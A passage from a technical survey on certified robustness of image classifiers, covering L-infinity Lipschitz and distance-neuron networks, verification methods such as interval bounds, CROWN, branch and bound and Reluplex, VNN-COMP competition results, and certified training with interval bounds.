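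How much generated data can help is uncertain. Brau and colleagues report that Prach and Lampert measured a gain of about five points of certified accuracy for each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set. At that rate, adding four million generated images, which is more than six doublings, would add over 30 points, but BRONet gained between 8 and 12. On ImageNet, which already has 1.28 million training images, adding two million generated ones improved BRONet's certified accuracy by three points at 36/255.

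### The L-infinity norm needs different neurons

If a network has Lipschitz constant 1 in the L-infinity norm, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes each score by at most $\varepsilon$. The top score can fall by $\varepsilon$ while another rises by $\varepsilon$, so the certified radius is half the margin between the top two scores. The natural way to build such a network from ordinary layers is to require the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights to sum to at most 1. Networks built this way have performed very badly, and *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2022) uses Boolean functions to explain why.

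The logical AND of $d$ bits is 1 only if every bit is 1. Any two different inputs are at L-infinity distance 1, so a classifier that compares distances to the nearest examples can certify a radius of ½ around every input. An ordinary Lipschitz network can't certify a radius of more than $1/(2d)$ around every input.

For AND, the all-ones input has $d$ neighbours with the opposite label, each made by switching off a single bit. Switching off bit $i$ changes a first-layer neuron by at most $|w_i|$. The neuron's absolute weights sum to at most 1, so its changes over all $d$ neighbours also sum to at most 1. A ReLU or any other unit with Lipschitz constant 1 can't increase these changes. Each neuron in the next layer combines these neurons with absolute weights that sum to at most 1, so the same bound holds there and, layer by layer, for each final score. The changes in the difference between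 the two scores therefore sum to at most 2, and for at least one neighbour the change is at most $2/d$. Since that neighbour has the opposite label, its margin and the margin of the all-ones input sum to at most $2/d$. The smaller margin is at most $1/d$, so the certified radius, which is half the margin, is at most $1/(2d)$ for that input. For MNIST's 784 pixels, the limit would be 0.0006, a fraction of one grey level. MNIST is a different dataset, but its pixels are also mostly close to black or white.

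The argument does not apply to neurons that compute a maximum or minimum. When all the bits are 1, switching off any one of them lowers their minimum by 1, yet the minimum still has Lipschitz constant 1. MaxMin units can also compute maxima and minima, but only of two values at a time, so a network needs at least about $\log_2 d$ layers to compute the maximum of $d$ inputs. For arbitrary Boolean functions, the necessary depth grows in proportion to $d$.

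Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, had already found neurons that work. Each one outputs the distance between its input and its weights, plus a constant:

$$u(x)=\|x-w\|_\infty+b .$$

By the triangle inequality, the neuron's output $u$ changes by no more than its input $x$ does. In the L-infinity norm, a layer changes by as much as its most affected neuron, so the layer also has Lipschitz constant 1. This fails for L2 distances, because many neurons can change at once and their changes add up. If every weight equals a large negative number $-k$ and $b=-k$, the neuron outputs the maximum of its inputs. Two layers of these neurons can represent any Boolean function exactly. Training them is awkward because the gradient reaches only the weight at which the distance is largest, so the 2021 networks used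 smoothed gradients.

SortNet (2022) uses all the values instead of only the largest. Each neuron adds a constant to each input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum with weights $(1-\rho),\ (1-\rho)\rho,\ (1-\rho)\rho^2, \ldots$ With $\rho=0$ this is a distance neuron. Sorting at every neuron would be slow, so during training the software deletes each value with probability $\rho$ and takes the maximum of the rest. The average result is exactly the weighted sum. For the values 3 and 1 with $\rho=0.5$, the weighted sum is 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. The random version gives 3 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 0 when both values are deleted, which also averages 1.75.

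On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet had a clean accuracy of 54.84% and a certified accuracy of 40.39%. The 2021 distance networks had reached 35.42% when combined with a small conventional network, and better training later raised distance networks alone to 40.06%, so most of the improvement came from training. On MNIST at 0.3, SortNet had a certified accuracy of 93.40%, compared with 2.0% for a MaxMin network, which fits the theory that shallow MaxMin networks lack the necessary maxima. SortNet scales poorly, with a certified accuracy of only 9.54% at 1/255 on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Its main layers are fully connected, so it also lacks the built-in treatment of neighbouring pixels that helps convolutional networks.

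### What 1-Lipschitz networks can represent

Low certified accuracy might mean that 1-Lipschitz networks are too restricted to represent a good classifier. The main tool for ruling this out is a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem by Anil and colleagues. It gives two conditions that together ensure that a family of 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed, bounded set of inputs can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on that set as closely as desired. The first is that the family contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. The second is that for any two inputs, and any two target values no further apart than the inputs, some member of the family has those values at those inputs.

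GroupSort networks with suitably limited weights meet both conditions in the L-infinity norm, and distance networks can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function in that norm. Ordinary Lipschitz networks cannot approximate every such function, whatever their size or activation function. When they approximate the maximum of $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, their worst-case error is at least $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2d}$. For large $d$, they can therefore do little better than a constant output of ½, which has a worst-case error of ½.

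For the L2 norm, the 2022 paper on SortNet left open whether MaxMin networks with bounded spectral norms can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. In 2025, Murari and colleagues proved that a different design, 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, so adding the input back compensates for what ReLU discards. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs, which classifiers with more than two classes compute. None of these theorems establishes how large the network must be or whether gradient descent will find the right weights.

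## Verifying a network that is already trained

Verification software needs no special layers. It takes a finished network, usually an ordinary one with ReLUs, and analyses it around one image at a time. For an image $x_0$ with predicted class $c$, it tries to show that

$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[F_c(x)-F_j(x)\big]>0$$

for every rival class $j$, which means nine minimisation problems per image on CIFAR-10. A positive lower bound on each minimum is enough. If a bound is negative and attacks have found no counterexample, the verifier needs a tighter bound.

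A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to compare the methods. Its margin is

$$m(x)=0.6-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1),\qquad -1\le x\le 1.$$

The margin is 0.6 for every $x$ up to 0, falls to 0.1 at $x=0.5$ and rises back to 0.6 at $x=1$. The minimum is 0.1, so the prediction is constant over the ball of radius 1 around 0. A sketch of the graph is enough to find the minimum here, but nobody can sketch a function of 3,072 pixel values.

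### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron's value. If the input $x$ to a layer $z=Wx+b$ lies within $r$ of a centre $\mu$, entry by entry, the output lies within $|W|r$ of $W\mu+b$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. The computation takes about as much work as two forward passes.

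In the example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. The other unit's input, $2x-1$, lies between −3 and 1, so its output also lies between 0 and 1. The worst combination gives a lower bound of 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4, which is negative and therefore inconclusive. That combination cannot occur, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ reaches 1 only at $x=1$, while $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is 0 only when $x \le 0.5$. The bound includes it because the separate intervals do not capture that both units depend on the same $x$.

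This loss grows with depth. Suppose ten linear layers alternately rotate a pair of values by 45 degrees and rotate it back. The true set of values ends up where it started, but each rotation widens the intervals by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so after ten layers they are 32 times too wide. Interval bounds are therefore almost useless on ordinary deep networks, though training can make them much tighter.

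### Lines instead of intervals

Linear relaxation keeps track of the dependence on $x$ by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. Let $l$ and $u$ be limits on the unit's input $z$. If $l\ge0$, the unit passes $z$ through unchanged, and if $u\le0$, it outputs zero, so neither case needs an approximation. In between, the unit is unstable, and

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for any slope }0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

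CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines these lines by backward substitution. It first writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line, so the result never exceeds the margin. It then writes every $z$ in terms of the previous layer, collects terms, and repeats until only the input is left. This gives a linear lower bound on the margin, $a\cdot x+k$, whose minimum over the L-infinity ball is $a\cdot x_0+k-\varepsilon\|a\|_1$, as for a linear classifier.

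In the example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has a negative weight and limits −1 and 1, so CROWN uses the upper line $(x+1)/2$. The other unit has a positive weight, so CROWN uses the lower line $\alpha(2x-1)$. Together they give

$$m(x)\ \ge\ 0.6-\frac{x+1}{2}+\alpha(2x-1)\ =\ 0.1-\alpha+(2\alpha-0.5)\,x .$$

CROWN keeps the area between the lines small with a rule of thumb that sets $\alpha$ to 1 if $u>-l$ and to 0 otherwise. Here $l=-3$ and $u=1$, so the slope is 0 and the bound is $0.1-0.5x$, which is −0.4 at $x=1$. This is no better than the interval bound, because with a slope of 0 the bound uses only the fact that the second ReLU's output is not negative.

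CROWN gives tighter bounds than intervals do, but takes much more computation. It needs $l$ and $u$ for each unstable unit, and finds them by running the same substitution from every hidden layer. For ten equally wide layers, that takes about 45 products of weight matrices for the lower bounds and as many for the upper bounds, whereas a forward pass multiplies each matrix by a single vector. CROWN also extends to other nonlinear units, such as the sigmoid, given valid bounding lines for them.

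Several verifiers use zonotopes, which carry the dependence on the input forward instead of substituting backward. Zonotopes enclose each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines of slope $u/(u-l)$. For the second ReLU in the example, this slope is 0.25, and the resulting lower bound on the margin is −0.15.

### Optimised slopes

Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the best one. In the example, the bound is $-0.4+\alpha$ for slopes up to 0.25 and $0.6-3\alpha$ for larger ones, so it peaks at −0.15 when the slope is 0.25. α-CROWN moves towards this peak by gradient ascent. If it stopped early, at a slope of 0.2, the bound would be −0.2, weaker but still valid.

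α-CROWN is one component of the verifier α,β-CROWN. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, its developers explain that they optimise the slopes behind the hidden neurons' limits together with those behind the final bound. Tighter limits on a hidden neuron bring its two lines closer together, and sometimes make the neuron stable.

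### The convex relaxation barrier

In the example, tuning the slopes cannot raise the bound above −0.15. Call a ReLU's output $h$. The conditions $h\ge0$, $h\ge z$ and the upper line enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$. A linear program can minimise the margin while letting each $h$ lie anywhere in its triangle. In the example, the minimum is at $x=0.5$, with the first ReLU's output at 0.75 instead of the true 0.5 and the second's at 0. The margin there is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15.

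*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman et al., 2019) showed that no method in a large family that relaxes each neuron separately, including CROWN, can give tighter bounds than this linear program. To measure how much tightness the faster methods lost, Salman et al. solved the linear programs exactly for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could break, so most of the looseness came from the triangle relaxation itself.

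The name "convex relaxation barrier" is slightly misleading, since the barrier applies only to methods that relax neurons one at a time. The smallest convex region around the joint behaviour of all the neurons would give the exact minimum, but describing that region is as hard as the original problem. Practical methods either add some information about how neurons vary together or split the problem into cases.

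### Relating neurons to each other

Cutting planes are the simplest addition. They are linear inequalities, often involving several neurons, that every real input satisfies but the relaxed solution may violate. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, two later extensions of CROWN, add them to bound propagation.

Semidefinite relaxation starts from an exact description of the ReLU:

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\,(h-z)=0 .$$

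The last condition contains products of variables. The relaxation replaces each product with a new variable and arranges the new variables in a matrix. True products would make this matrix positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues, and the relaxation keeps only that requirement. Raghunathan and colleagues used this method for their MNIST certificates. In the example, however, it gives −0.15 again.

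A stronger version also uses the fact that the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. Write $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $s_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ and $s_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x)$. Then, for every $x$,

$$m(x)=0.1+\tfrac12(1-2h_1+h_2)^2+h_1s_2+\tfrac12h_2+s_1h_2 .$$

Every term after the 0.1 is at least zero, so the margin is at least 0.1. This bound equals the true minimum, and the proof does not split into cases.

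Rosen (2026), in *$(\text{DNN})^2$*, applies this "doubly non-negative" relaxation to ReLU networks. The bounds were consistently tighter than those of the standard semidefinite method and often matched the exact answer. However, the usual solvers cannot handle the matrix for networks of practical size. Rosen's method factorises the matrix into smaller pieces, but the new problem may have local minima, and a local minimum is not a valid lower bound. A second procedure therefore searches for a proof that the solution is globally optimal. None of the teams in the 2026 verification competition lists semidefinite programming among its techniques.

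### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers get past the barrier by picking an unstable ReLU and splitting the problem in two, one with the unit on ($z\ge0$) and one with it off ($z\le0$). The unit is linear in each case, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. The lower bound for the whole ball is the smaller of the two lower bounds.

Take the sign of $x$ in the example. If $x\le0$, both ReLUs output zero and the margin is exactly 0.6. If $x\ge0$, the first ReLU outputs $x$ and only the second is unstable, so the margin is at least

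$$0.6-x+\alpha(2x-1).$$

A slope of 0.5 cancels $x$ and leaves 0.1. The minimum over the ball is therefore at least 0.1, which proves robustness.

With a slope of 0 or 1, the bound for $x\ge0$ would be −0.4, and the verifier would have to split again. Splitting on the second ReLU first avoids this. If $2x-1\ge0$, then $x$ is at least 0.5, both units are on, and the margin is $x-0.4\ge0.1$. If $2x-1\le0$, then $x$ lies between −1 and 0.5. Over this shorter range the upper line for the first ReLU is $(x+1)/3$, so the margin is at least $0.6-(x+1)/3\ge0.1$. Choosing a good neuron to split can greatly reduce the number of cases the verifier must check, and some verifiers compute quick bounds for several candidate splits before choosing one.

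The example hides a difficulty, because with a single input each split simply shortens the interval for $x$. In an image network, the condition that a hidden unit is on cuts the ball along a complicated surface, while CROWN minimises over the whole ball. β-CROWN brings the condition into the bound. Suppose the verifier has split on both units and is examining the case where the first is on and the second is off. The margin is then $0.6-x$, whose minimum over the whole ball is −0.4 at $x=1$. But $x=1$ violates the condition $2x-1\le0$. For any $\beta\ge0$, that condition makes $\beta(2x-1)$ zero or negative, so

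$$m(x)\ \ge\ 0.6-x+\beta(2x-1)$$

for all inputs that belong to this case. With $\beta=0.5$ the right-hand side is 0.1 everywhere. As with the slopes, every permitted value of $\beta$ gives a valid bound, and gradient ascent looks for a good one.

In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues use linear bounds to discard parts of a problem before splitting it. CROWN's bound in the example was $0.1-0.5x$, which is positive for every $x$ below 0.2, so any counterexample must lie between 0.2 and 1. On that range the first ReLU is always on, and a slope of 0.5 for the second again gives a lower bound of 0.1, this time without a split. The developers of α,β-CROWN report that clipping cut both the problem size and the total running time by more than half on some control problems.

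If $k$ units are unstable, there can be up to $2^k$ cases, which is more than a billion for $k=30$. Branch and bound is practical only when most cases end after a few splits. Graphics processors help by bounding many cases at once. With enough time the method is complete, because a case with no unstable units left is an ordinary linear program. Verifiers can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. That works well with five inputs, where halving every range produces 32 boxes, but halving the range of each CIFAR-10 pixel value would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes.

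### Mixed-integer programming and Reluplex

General-purpose optimisation software can do the splitting too. Mixed-integer programming describes an unstable ReLU with a switch $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le z-l\,(1-a).$$

These conditions force $h=z$ when $a=1$ and $h=0$ when $a=0$. If the solver lets $a$ take fractional values, the conditions give the triangle relaxation again. In the example, the solver's first solution is −0.15, at $x=0.5$ and $a=0.75$. It then solves the problem separately for $a=0$ and $a=1$, which is the same split on the sign of $x$. α,β-CROWN uses this formulation for smaller networks, with limits $l$ and $u$ from α-CROWN.

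Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, looks for a counterexample instead of computing a bound. It extends the simplex method for linear programs by treating each ReLU's input and output as separate variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU equation. It fixes these violations one at a time, and splits on a ReLU if it has to fix that ReLU too often. In the example, the solver would look for values with $0.6-h_1+h_2\le0$. If $x\le0$, then $h_1=0$ and $h_2$ would have to be −0.6 or less, which is impossible. If $x\ge0$, then $h_1=x$ and $h_2\le x-0.6$. Since $h_2$ is at least 0 and at least $2x-1$, $x$ would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. Neither case has a solution, so there is no counterexample.

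NeuralSAT, a current verifier, combines this kind of search with bound propagation. It also uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of on and off choices leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records the combination and avoids it elsewhere in the search.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

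### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues' proof that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks turns logic puzzles into networks. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions, such as "A, or not B, or C". A compact version of the construction uses one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each logical variable and defines the margin as

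$$m(x)=\sum_{\text{clauses}}\mathrm{ReLU}(1-t_1-t_2-t_3)+\sum_i\big(x_i-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)\big).$$

Here each $t$ is $x_i$ if the clause contains the variable and $1-x_i$ if it contains its negation.

The second sum is zero if every $x_i$ is 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. When every $x_i$ is 0 or 1, a clause contributes 0 if at least one of its conditions holds and 1 if none does. The margin therefore reaches zero somewhere in the ball of radius ½ around the all-½ input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and hence every problem in NP.

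NP-completeness also means that someone who knows which ReLUs are on at a counterexample can quickly confirm that one exists. Fixing each ReLU as on or off makes the network linear, so a linear program can check for a counterexample. Whether any algorithm can solve all NP-complete problems in polynomial time is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and particular networks may be much easier to verify. VNN-COMP includes a benchmark of 100 logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, encoded as ReLU networks in a similar way. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the zonotope-based verifier CORA solved all 100.

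Networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)=t$ for any number $t$, a designer can replace a linear connection with two unstable units without changing any output. ReluSplitter, another VNN-COMP benchmark, similarly makes networks harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones while preserving the function. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the benchmark's 220 problems, and the runner-up solved 77.

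### What current tools can verify

In VNN-COMP, a tool earns ten points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark then receives 100 points, and the others receive proportionally fewer. The problems in a benchmark normally have a combined time limit of six hours.

Eight teams entered the 2025 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, and one withdrew. The other seven competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones in July 2026. The table lists the leading scores on the regular benchmarks.

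| Tool | 2025 (maximum 1,600) | 2026 (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. Vibecheck came close to it in its first year. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it combines most of the techniques above, including zonotopes, optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 regular problems, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

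The 2026 entry SuperSimple does no splitting, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN helps to measure what splitting contributes. SuperSimple runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if these fail. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. On the CORA benchmark of fully connected image classifiers, it proved 21 and α,β-CROWN proved 25. Splitting was therefore needed for many of the ACAS Xu proofs but added little on CORA, where attacks settled most of the problems by finding counterexamples.

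The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on the image classifiers in 2025.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA (MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10) | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| MetaRoom (tiny camera movements) | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
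| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The time limit was 100 seconds per problem for the ResNets and transformers, and 480 seconds for the traffic signs. Kaulen and colleagues report that one tool, NNV, produced more proofs on CIFAR-100, but at least 19 of its 190 proofs were wrong.

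These counts are not certified accuracies, because several benchmarks exclude easy problems. For the ResNets, they exclude images that plain CROWN could verify. For the transformers, they also exclude images that a strong PGD attack could break.

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems. But in some of those problems only a single pixel can change, so most ReLUs can stay stable. The transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, yet more than a third of their problems remained undecided even at a radius of 1/255. Their attention layers are harder to bound with linear functions than ReLUs are.

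On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 problems in 2025 and 160 of 200 in 2026, with the same total time. The VNN-COMP organizers ask benchmark proposers to generate their problems from a random seed, so the images may have changed. Still, the rise of 15.5 percentage points is larger than chance would normally produce between two random sets of 200.

In 2026, Konstantin Kaulen proposed a benchmark of networks trained for verification. To build it, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks with seven layers each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, or 5%. The benchmark contains 60 problems from these runs, including 18 that had timed out. In the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes per problem, α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

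These runs also show that verification depends strongly on training. One of the six networks has a clean accuracy of 83.54% on CIFAR-10, and α,β-CROWN settled all but 6.58% of its test images at a radius of 2/255. The same verifier had certified none of ten images for the adversarially trained network of Melis and colleagues.

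## Training networks that verifiers can certify

Certified training makes networks easier to verify by including a verifier's bounds in the training loss, so that gradient descent moves the weights toward values that make those bounds tight. The methods below concern ReLU networks and the L-infinity norm.

### Bounding the worst-case loss from both sides

Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss over each perturbation ball. Computing it exactly is as hard as complete verification, so adversarial training settles for the lower bound that an attack finds. A verifier can supply an upper bound instead. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the differences between the true class's score and the others:

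$$L(x,y)=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-(F_y(x)-F_j(x))}\Big).$$

The loss rises whenever one of these differences falls. If a verifier proves that $F_y-F_j$ never drops below $d_j$ within the ball, then

$$L_{\text{ver}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-d_j}\Big)$$

is at least as large as the loss at any point in the ball.

The one-input network from the last section has the margin $0.6-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ for inputs between −1 and 1. With two classes, a margin $m$ gives a loss of $\log(1+e^{-m})$. At the clean input $x=0$, the margin is 0.6 and the loss is 0.437. The worst input is $x=0.5$, where the margin is 0.1 and the loss is 0.644. Interval bounds prove only that the margin is at least −0.4, which gives an upper bound of 0.913 on the worst-case loss. A gradient-based attack that starts at $x=-0.5$ stays there because the gradient is zero, so its estimate of the worst-case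 loss is 0.437.

The loss in adversarial training can fall just because the attack fails to find adversarial examples that still exist, but an upper bound on the worst-case loss accounts for those examples too. If $L_{\text{ver}}$ is below $\log 2$ (about 0.693), every $d_j is positive, so the training image has a certificate.

### Training on interval bounds

The IBP loss is $L_{\text{ver}}$ with bounds from interval arithmetic. Mirman et al. and Gowal et al. both proposed training on such bounds in 2018. Each batch takes about twice as long as in ordinary training.

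Merging the last layer with the subtraction of scores can tighten the bounds. Suppose two classes both give weight 1 to a hidden unit whose output lies between 0 and 1. Bounding the two scores separately allows their difference to be as low as −1. After merging, the two weights cancel, so the unit contributes 0 to the difference.

Training is hard to start because the initial bounds are enormous. Under a common random initialisation, a neuron with 1,000 inputs has weights with an average absolute value of 0.039. Interval arithmetic adds up these absolute values, so the layer widens the intervals about 39-fold. A ReLU then removes roughly half the width. Six such layers widen the intervals by a factor of about 50 million, so the loss carries almost no information about the classifier.

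The standard remedy is to raise $\varepsilon$ gradually from zero. At $\varepsilon=0$ the intervals have no width and the IBP loss equals the ordinary loss, so the network first learns to classify and then adapts as the ball grows. Gowal and colleagues also blended the two losses during this ramp-up,

$$\kappa\,L(x,y)+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{IBP}}(x,y),$$

with $\kappa$ falling from 1. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, recount that this early recipe needed hundreds of ramp-up epochs.

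Shi and colleagues shortened the training schedule in 2021. They scaled the initial weights to stop the interval widths from growing out of control, and added a penalty during ramp-up that stabilises the bounds and controls how many neurons are active. They also put batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values using the current batch's statistics, before every ReLU. Later methods kept all three changes. A typical CIFAR-10 run at radius 2/255 now has one epoch at $\varepsilon=0$, 80 epochs of ramp-up and about 80 more at the full radius.

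IBP training produces networks that are easy to certify but much less accurate than those from ordinary training. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) trained the field's usual seven-layer network with many methods in one codebase. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 91.27% clean accuracy. IBP training for a radius of 2/255 gave 67.49% clean accuracy and 55.99% certified accuracy.

### Why tighter bounds often train worse networks

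The obvious improvement is to train on tighter bounds. In 2018, Wong and Kolter computed the loss on bounds from a linear relaxation. In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN-IBP, a compromise that takes less computation. It bounds the hidden neurons with intervals and runs CROWN's backward substitution only once, from the final layer. During ramp-up, it can shift gradually from these bounds to pure interval bounds. Xu and colleagues then divided the work by the number of classes by bounding the loss directly instead of bounding every score difference.

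Training with tighter bounds has often produced worse networks. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 32.59% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while IBP reached 35.28%. But CROWN-IBP did better on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 57.11% to IBP's 55.99%, and on TinyImageNet (64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes) at 1/255, with 22.14% to 19.82%. Because CROWN-IBP is partly an interval method, these results do not show that training with fully linear bounds would work well.

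In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Nikola Jovanović and colleagues traced the problem to the shape of the loss. Gradient descent needs a loss that changes gradually with the weights, but CROWN's bounds can jump. For a margin of $0.5+\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, where $z$ ranges from −1 to $u$, CROWN sets the slope of the lower line to 0 if $u\le1$ and to 1 if $u>1$. At $u=1$ the line is $0$, so the bound on the margin is 0.5. At $u=1.01$ the line is $z$, which can be as low as −1, so the bound drops to −0.5. A tiny change in the weights has then raised the loss from 0.474 to 0.974, and the gradient does not reflect this jump.

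Zonotope bounds change continuously with the weights, but they have another weakness, which Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. The slope $u/(u-l)$ of each pair of lines depends on the limits $l$ and $u$, which depend on all the earlier weights and slopes, so the bound is a complicated function of the weights. In measurements on a five-layer MNIST network, CROWN had more discontinuities than the other relaxations. The zonotope method DeepZ was continuous but became highly sensitive very early in training. Interval bounds contain only sums, absolute values and ReLUs, so they also change continuously.

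If this explanation is right, smoothing the loss should help the tighter relaxations. Balauca and colleagues have since used Gaussian smoothing to train with them, but Mao and colleagues report that intervals remain the most effective choice.

A second explanation concerns the networks that IBP training produces. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures how close interval bounds come to the best possible ones. Its measure, propagation tightness, is the width of the exact output range divided by the width of the interval bound. Both widths are computed with each ReLU replaced by a linear function that matches it locally. A value of 1 means that the interval bound matches the exact range. For the ten rotating layers in the last section, whose intervals were 32 times too wide, the tightness is 1/32, or about 0.03.

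For networks of linear layers, the analysis proves that tightness falls with width and depth at initialisation and rises during IBP training. Experiments on ReLU networks showed the same pattern, and training methods that did not use IBP did not raise tightness. IBP training therefore changes the network until IBP's normally loose bounds are tight enough for certification. This strongly constrains the weights. Intervals are loose when contributions along different paths cancel, so the network has to avoid such cancellations even where they would help it classify.

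This constraint can be too strong. On MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues found that networks with lower tightness had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had tightness near zero. At the larger radii, 0.3 and 8/255, the relationship was unclear, although all the networks were much tighter. A strong verifier can make up for loose intervals when $\varepsilon$ is small, so training does not have to make them tight.

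### What interval bounds cannot do

Interval analysis cannot give exact bounds for some functions, no matter how the network computes them. For example, a network can compute $|x|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. For inputs between $-a$ and $a$, the true maximum is $a$, but interval analysis gives an upper bound of $2a$ because it bounds each ReLU by $a$ separately and adds the bounds. Every other ReLU network for $|x|$ also gets an upper bound that is too high when $a$ is small.

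To see why, suppose that a network does. Its output equals the upper limit at both ends, $x=-a$ and $x=a$. Interval arithmetic adds the limits of a neuron's incoming terms to get the neuron's limit. No term can exceed its own limit, so every term must also reach its limit at both ends. The same argument applies one layer down, and so on to the first layer. If a ReLU outputs zero at both ends, then for small enough $a$ it is also zero in between, and the argument can stop there. Before its ReLU, a first-layer neuron computes $ux+c$, which has the same value at $-a$ and $a$ only if $u=0$. The whole network would therefore be constant near zero, but $|x|$ is not.

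The argument rules out exact bounds but not close ones, so it does not limit certified accuracy. It does show that some of the looseness comes from intervals themselves. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) cites recent work in which networks trained with tighter relaxations have greater representational power. However, it is hard to find good weights for these networks by gradient descent.

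### Small boxes, split networks and weighted sums

The most successful methods since 2022 combine attacks with interval bounds. They yield looser intervals but a more accurate network, and use branch and bound to certify it after training.

SABR, from Müller and colleagues, computes interval bounds over a small box inside the ball. It first runs PGD to find a point $x_{\text{adv}}$ with a high loss. It then places a box of radius $\lambda\varepsilon$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, centred on $x_{\text{adv}}$ or, if the box would extend outside the ball, on the nearest point where it fits. The IBP loss is computed over this box.

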